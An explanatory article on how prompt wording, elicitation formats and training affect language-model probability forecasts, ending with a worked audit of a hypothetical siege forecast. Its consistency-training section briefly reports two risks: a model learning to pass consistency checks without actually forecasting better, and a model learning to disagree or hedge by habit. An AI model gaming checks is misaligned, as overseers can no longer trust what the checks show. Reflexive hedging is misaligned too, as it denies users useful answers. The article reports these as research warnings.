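It is doubtful that a prompt can make a model forecast more carefully, at least for models from 2024. If one could, it might also make the model harder to sway. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 short prompts with a plain request for a probability, using 100 ForecastBench questions and four models. It then tested 18 longer prompts on six models, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini.

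In the main analysis, none of the 55 prompts significantly improved the Brier score (lower is better), and three worsened it. Telling models to use Bayesian reasoning raised the score by 0.030, a "propose, evaluate, select" procedure raised it by 0.033, and a long prompt about conditional odds, written by superforecasters, raised it by 0.023. Warnings about anchoring and overconfidence made almost no difference. The best short prompt asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. It lowered the score by 0.014, but this was significant only in a simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and models.

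Prompting these models to use Bayes' rule made their forecasts less accurate, although the rule is a good standard for judging how far a forecast should move. With the Bayesian prompt, forecasts were on average 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request. Much of that extra confidence was probably misplaced, given the drop in accuracy.

The study can't show whether any prompt reduces framing effects, because it used only one wording of each question. A framing effect could also be too small to detect. Wording that shifts a correct forecast by 0.10 raises the expected Brier score by only 0.01, and each estimated change in the score had a standard error of about 0.005.

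The instructions did change the forecasts, though. On the same 100 questions, the average forecast was 38.4% with a prompt about base rates and similar cases, and 50% with the conditional-odds prompt. Someone who tries several prompts and keeps the answer they like best can therefore slant a forecast without changing the question's wording. Choosing the instructions before seeing any answers prevents this.

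### One number or several

Forecasters sometimes ask a model for several estimates in one answer and average them, hoping to reduce the effect of whatever influenced the first. Jhang tested this in November 2026 by asking for either one number or five estimates with weights that sum to 1. The questions covered everyday judgments, quantities and arithmetic. One question asked GPT-6.1 Sol how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. The model answered 2% when asked for one number, and its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5% and averaged 1.9%.

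Asking for five estimates instead of one had no consistent effect on anchoring. Qwen3 8B's anchoring index fell from 0.95 to 0.34, while GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. The largest confirmed effect was harmful. When the prompt stated that an outcome had happened and then asked for its probability, GPT-OSS-120B's answers fell short of 100% by about 10 points more with five estimates than with one.

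A follow-up on four models, including Qwen3 8B again, tested asking for several estimates separately from asking for weights. Some problems required Bayes' rule. Others gave either success rates or failure rates for two groups and asked for the overall chance of success, so the correct answer was the same under both wordings. The figures are in percentage points.

| Requested answer | Error, Bayes problems | Error, reworded problems | Gap between the two wordings |
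| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One number | 5.1 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Arithmetic steps, then one number | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Several estimates | 7.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Asking for weights made all three results worse. The weights themselves did little harm, since averaging the same estimates equally changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. Instead, the request apparently led the models to produce worse estimates. The benefit of weighted estimates on the reworded problems also came mostly from one model, Gemma 4. For the other three models, weighted estimates raised the error by an average of 2.8 points compared with a single number.

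Writing out the arithmetic removed the framing effect completely, but only because arithmetic can solve these problems. Nobody can calculate the probability that Velmar falls this way, but the finding is useful for parts of a question, such as converting a monthly casualty rate into an expected total by 30 June.

### Defaults, labels and informed advice

Jhang also ran an experiment similar to the proposed lottery test, but on everyday decisions. Models gave the probability that one of two options was better for a person. Some prompts labelled an option as the status quo and others as the preselected default, and both kinds included a statement that the label was random. In a third set, an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended the option.

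The random labels had no confirmed effect in any model, whereas the adviser's endorsement moved the answers by more than 5 percentage points in every model. A rational forecaster should respond in roughly this way. The pattern also differs from the behavior of the very small models that followed a predictor whose picks were no better than chance. Jhang notes that the lack of a confirmed effect doesn't prove the labels had none.

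Asking for five estimates weakened the response to advice in GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The adviser knew the person's circumstances, so the models may have discounted useful evidence. Counting every shift as bias would miss this possibility. Tests of a remedy for slanted questions should likewise check that it reduces the response to "I'm convinced Velmar is lost" without reducing the response to a report from someone who has inspected the road.

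### Spreading the runs over paraphrases

Averaging many answers to the same question reduces noise, but not errors caused by the wording. In one test by Imel and Jin, averaging 80 answers to each question reduced Llama's complement gap only from 0.184 to 0.168.

Paraphrases reduce more of the error for the same number of runs. Let w be the standard deviation between the average answers to different paraphrases, and r the standard deviation between repeated answers to one of them. With k paraphrases and N runs in total, the standard error of the overall average is

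√(w²/k + r²/N).

Suppose forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.05 between wordings (w) and 0.04 between runs of the same wording (r). Spreading ten runs evenly over five paraphrases, instead of using one wording for all ten, halves the standard error from 0.052 to 0.026.

The formula assumes that the forecast errors from different paraphrases are independent. Five versions of "now that the defence is collapsing" share the same slant, so averaging their forecasts reduces random variation but leaves the slant in place. The paraphrases should all come from the neutral question.

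Plain paraphrases also provide a baseline for judging the effect of slanted wording. Hwang and colleagues found that retellings emphasising particular values changed 36% to 47% of decisions in three small models, compared with 18% to 22% for plain paraphrases. Vivid retellings changed 9% to 17%, no more than plain paraphrases did, but without that baseline the changes would have looked like a framing effect.

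### Numbers, words and unusual scales

When a model answers "likely" or "unlikely", the reader has to guess the probability. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to translate eleven such expressions into numbers. The models' numbers were mostly close to people's, but they put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with about 37% in human studies. The numbers also varied more between models for "possible" than for any other expression.

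This matters when one model summarises the news for another. If the first writes that a blockade is "possible" to mean a one-in-three chance, the second may treat it as a 50% chance. Petridis and colleagues also had models turn a number into words and then, in a new conversation, turn the words back into a number. Most models recovered a number close to the original, but a few did no better than chance. Probabilities should therefore stay as numbers at every step.

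Asking for numbers lets a model copy figures from the prompt. Jhang tried to prevent this with unusual scales. When models answered out of 100, a figure from the prompt appeared among their estimates 31% of the time, compared with 1% when they answered out of 13. But the average error rose by 6.8 points, and once the answers were converted to percentages, they matched the prompt's figures about as often as before, so an ordinary percentage scale is the better choice.

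### Training for the same answer

Developers could make careful prompting less necessary by training a model to give the same forecast with and without a leading cue. Bhalla and Gligorić propose something similar, in which a model learns from pairs of prompts that push it in opposite directions. A simple version would penalise the model by

[F(question with cue) − F(neutral question)]².

If the model answers 0.50 with the cue and 0.30 without it, the penalty is 0.04. Training would push the two answers together.

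The penalty for inconsistency is the same whether both answers move to 0.30, 0.50 or a useless value such as 0.99, so the training also needs to reward accuracy. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for consistency could learn to pass the checks without forecasting better. Bhalla and Gligorić warn that a model trained to resist users could learn to disagree or hedge by habit.

When a cue carries information, such as a report that the supply road is cut, the model should update its forecast by Bayes' rule rather than give the same answer as before. Atwell and colleagues trained a small Llama model with targets set this way.

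### A worked audit of one question

The following audit combines the best-supported methods. It is based on the evidence but is not a published protocol, and its numbers are invented.

The asker writes the resolution criteria for control of Velmar on 30 June 2027, searches for news from those criteria alone, and saves the articles. The model then gets four wordings, ten times each, always in a new conversation with the same articles and the same instructions. Each time it gives the probability of the event as stated. (If the model's answers barely vary, ten paraphrases of each wording should replace the ten repeats.)

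| Wording | Average answer | Standard deviation | Implied probability of control | Standard error of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will the army control Velmar? | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.019 |
| Will the army not control Velmar? | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.022 |
| Now that the defence is collapsing, will the army control Velmar? | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.025 |
| Now that the defence is collapsing, will the army not control Velmar? | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.022 |

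Repeated answers to the same wording have a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.08. The average of ten answers has a standard deviation of 0.019 to 0.025, as the last column shows.

The complement gap for the neutral pair is 0.31 + 0.77 − 1 = 0.08, with a standard error of √(0.019² + 0.022²) = 0.029. The gap is 2.7 times its standard error, so the model probably favors whichever statement the prompt contains. The pair with the premise has a gap of 0.06 and a standard error of 0.034, so that gap could be due to chance.

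Adding the premise raises the average forecast across both polarities from 0.27 to 0.43. This premise shift of 0.16 has a standard error of 0.022, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

If the complement gap and the premise shift are each below 0.05 and less than twice their standard errors, the asker reports the neutral average as a single number. Otherwise, the asker reports a range from the lowest implied probability minus two standard errors to the highest plus two standard errors. The 0.05 cut-off is a judgment call, and the asker should set it before running the audit.

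Which rows count toward the range depends on the saved articles:

- If they contradict the premise, only the neutral pair counts. The range runs from 0.23 − 0.044 to 0.31 + 0.038, or 0.19 to 0.35, with 0.27 as the central figure.
- If they leave the premise open, the asker reports two ranges: 0.19 to 0.35 without the claim, and 0.36 to 0.51 for a reader who accepts it.
- If they confirm the premise, all four rows count, and the range is 0.19 to 0.51. The model had the same articles each time, so a shift of 0.16 means that it either missed the evidence under the neutral wording or gave the asker's remark too much weight.

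Suppose the articles report that the defenders have lost two suburbs but stopped the advance there. The halted advance contradicts a collapse, so the asker reports a range of 0.19 to 0.35. Someone who had asked the third question once and no others would typically have got an answer near 0.46.

The range shows how much the forecast depends on the wording. It is not 95% likely to contain the true probability, because a model that has misunderstood the siege can be wrong by the same amount under all four wordings. The audit also tests only one premise, which favours the army. Anyone who expects readers on both sides should add a pair that begins "Now that the relief column is approaching", which raises the total from 40 forecasts to 60.
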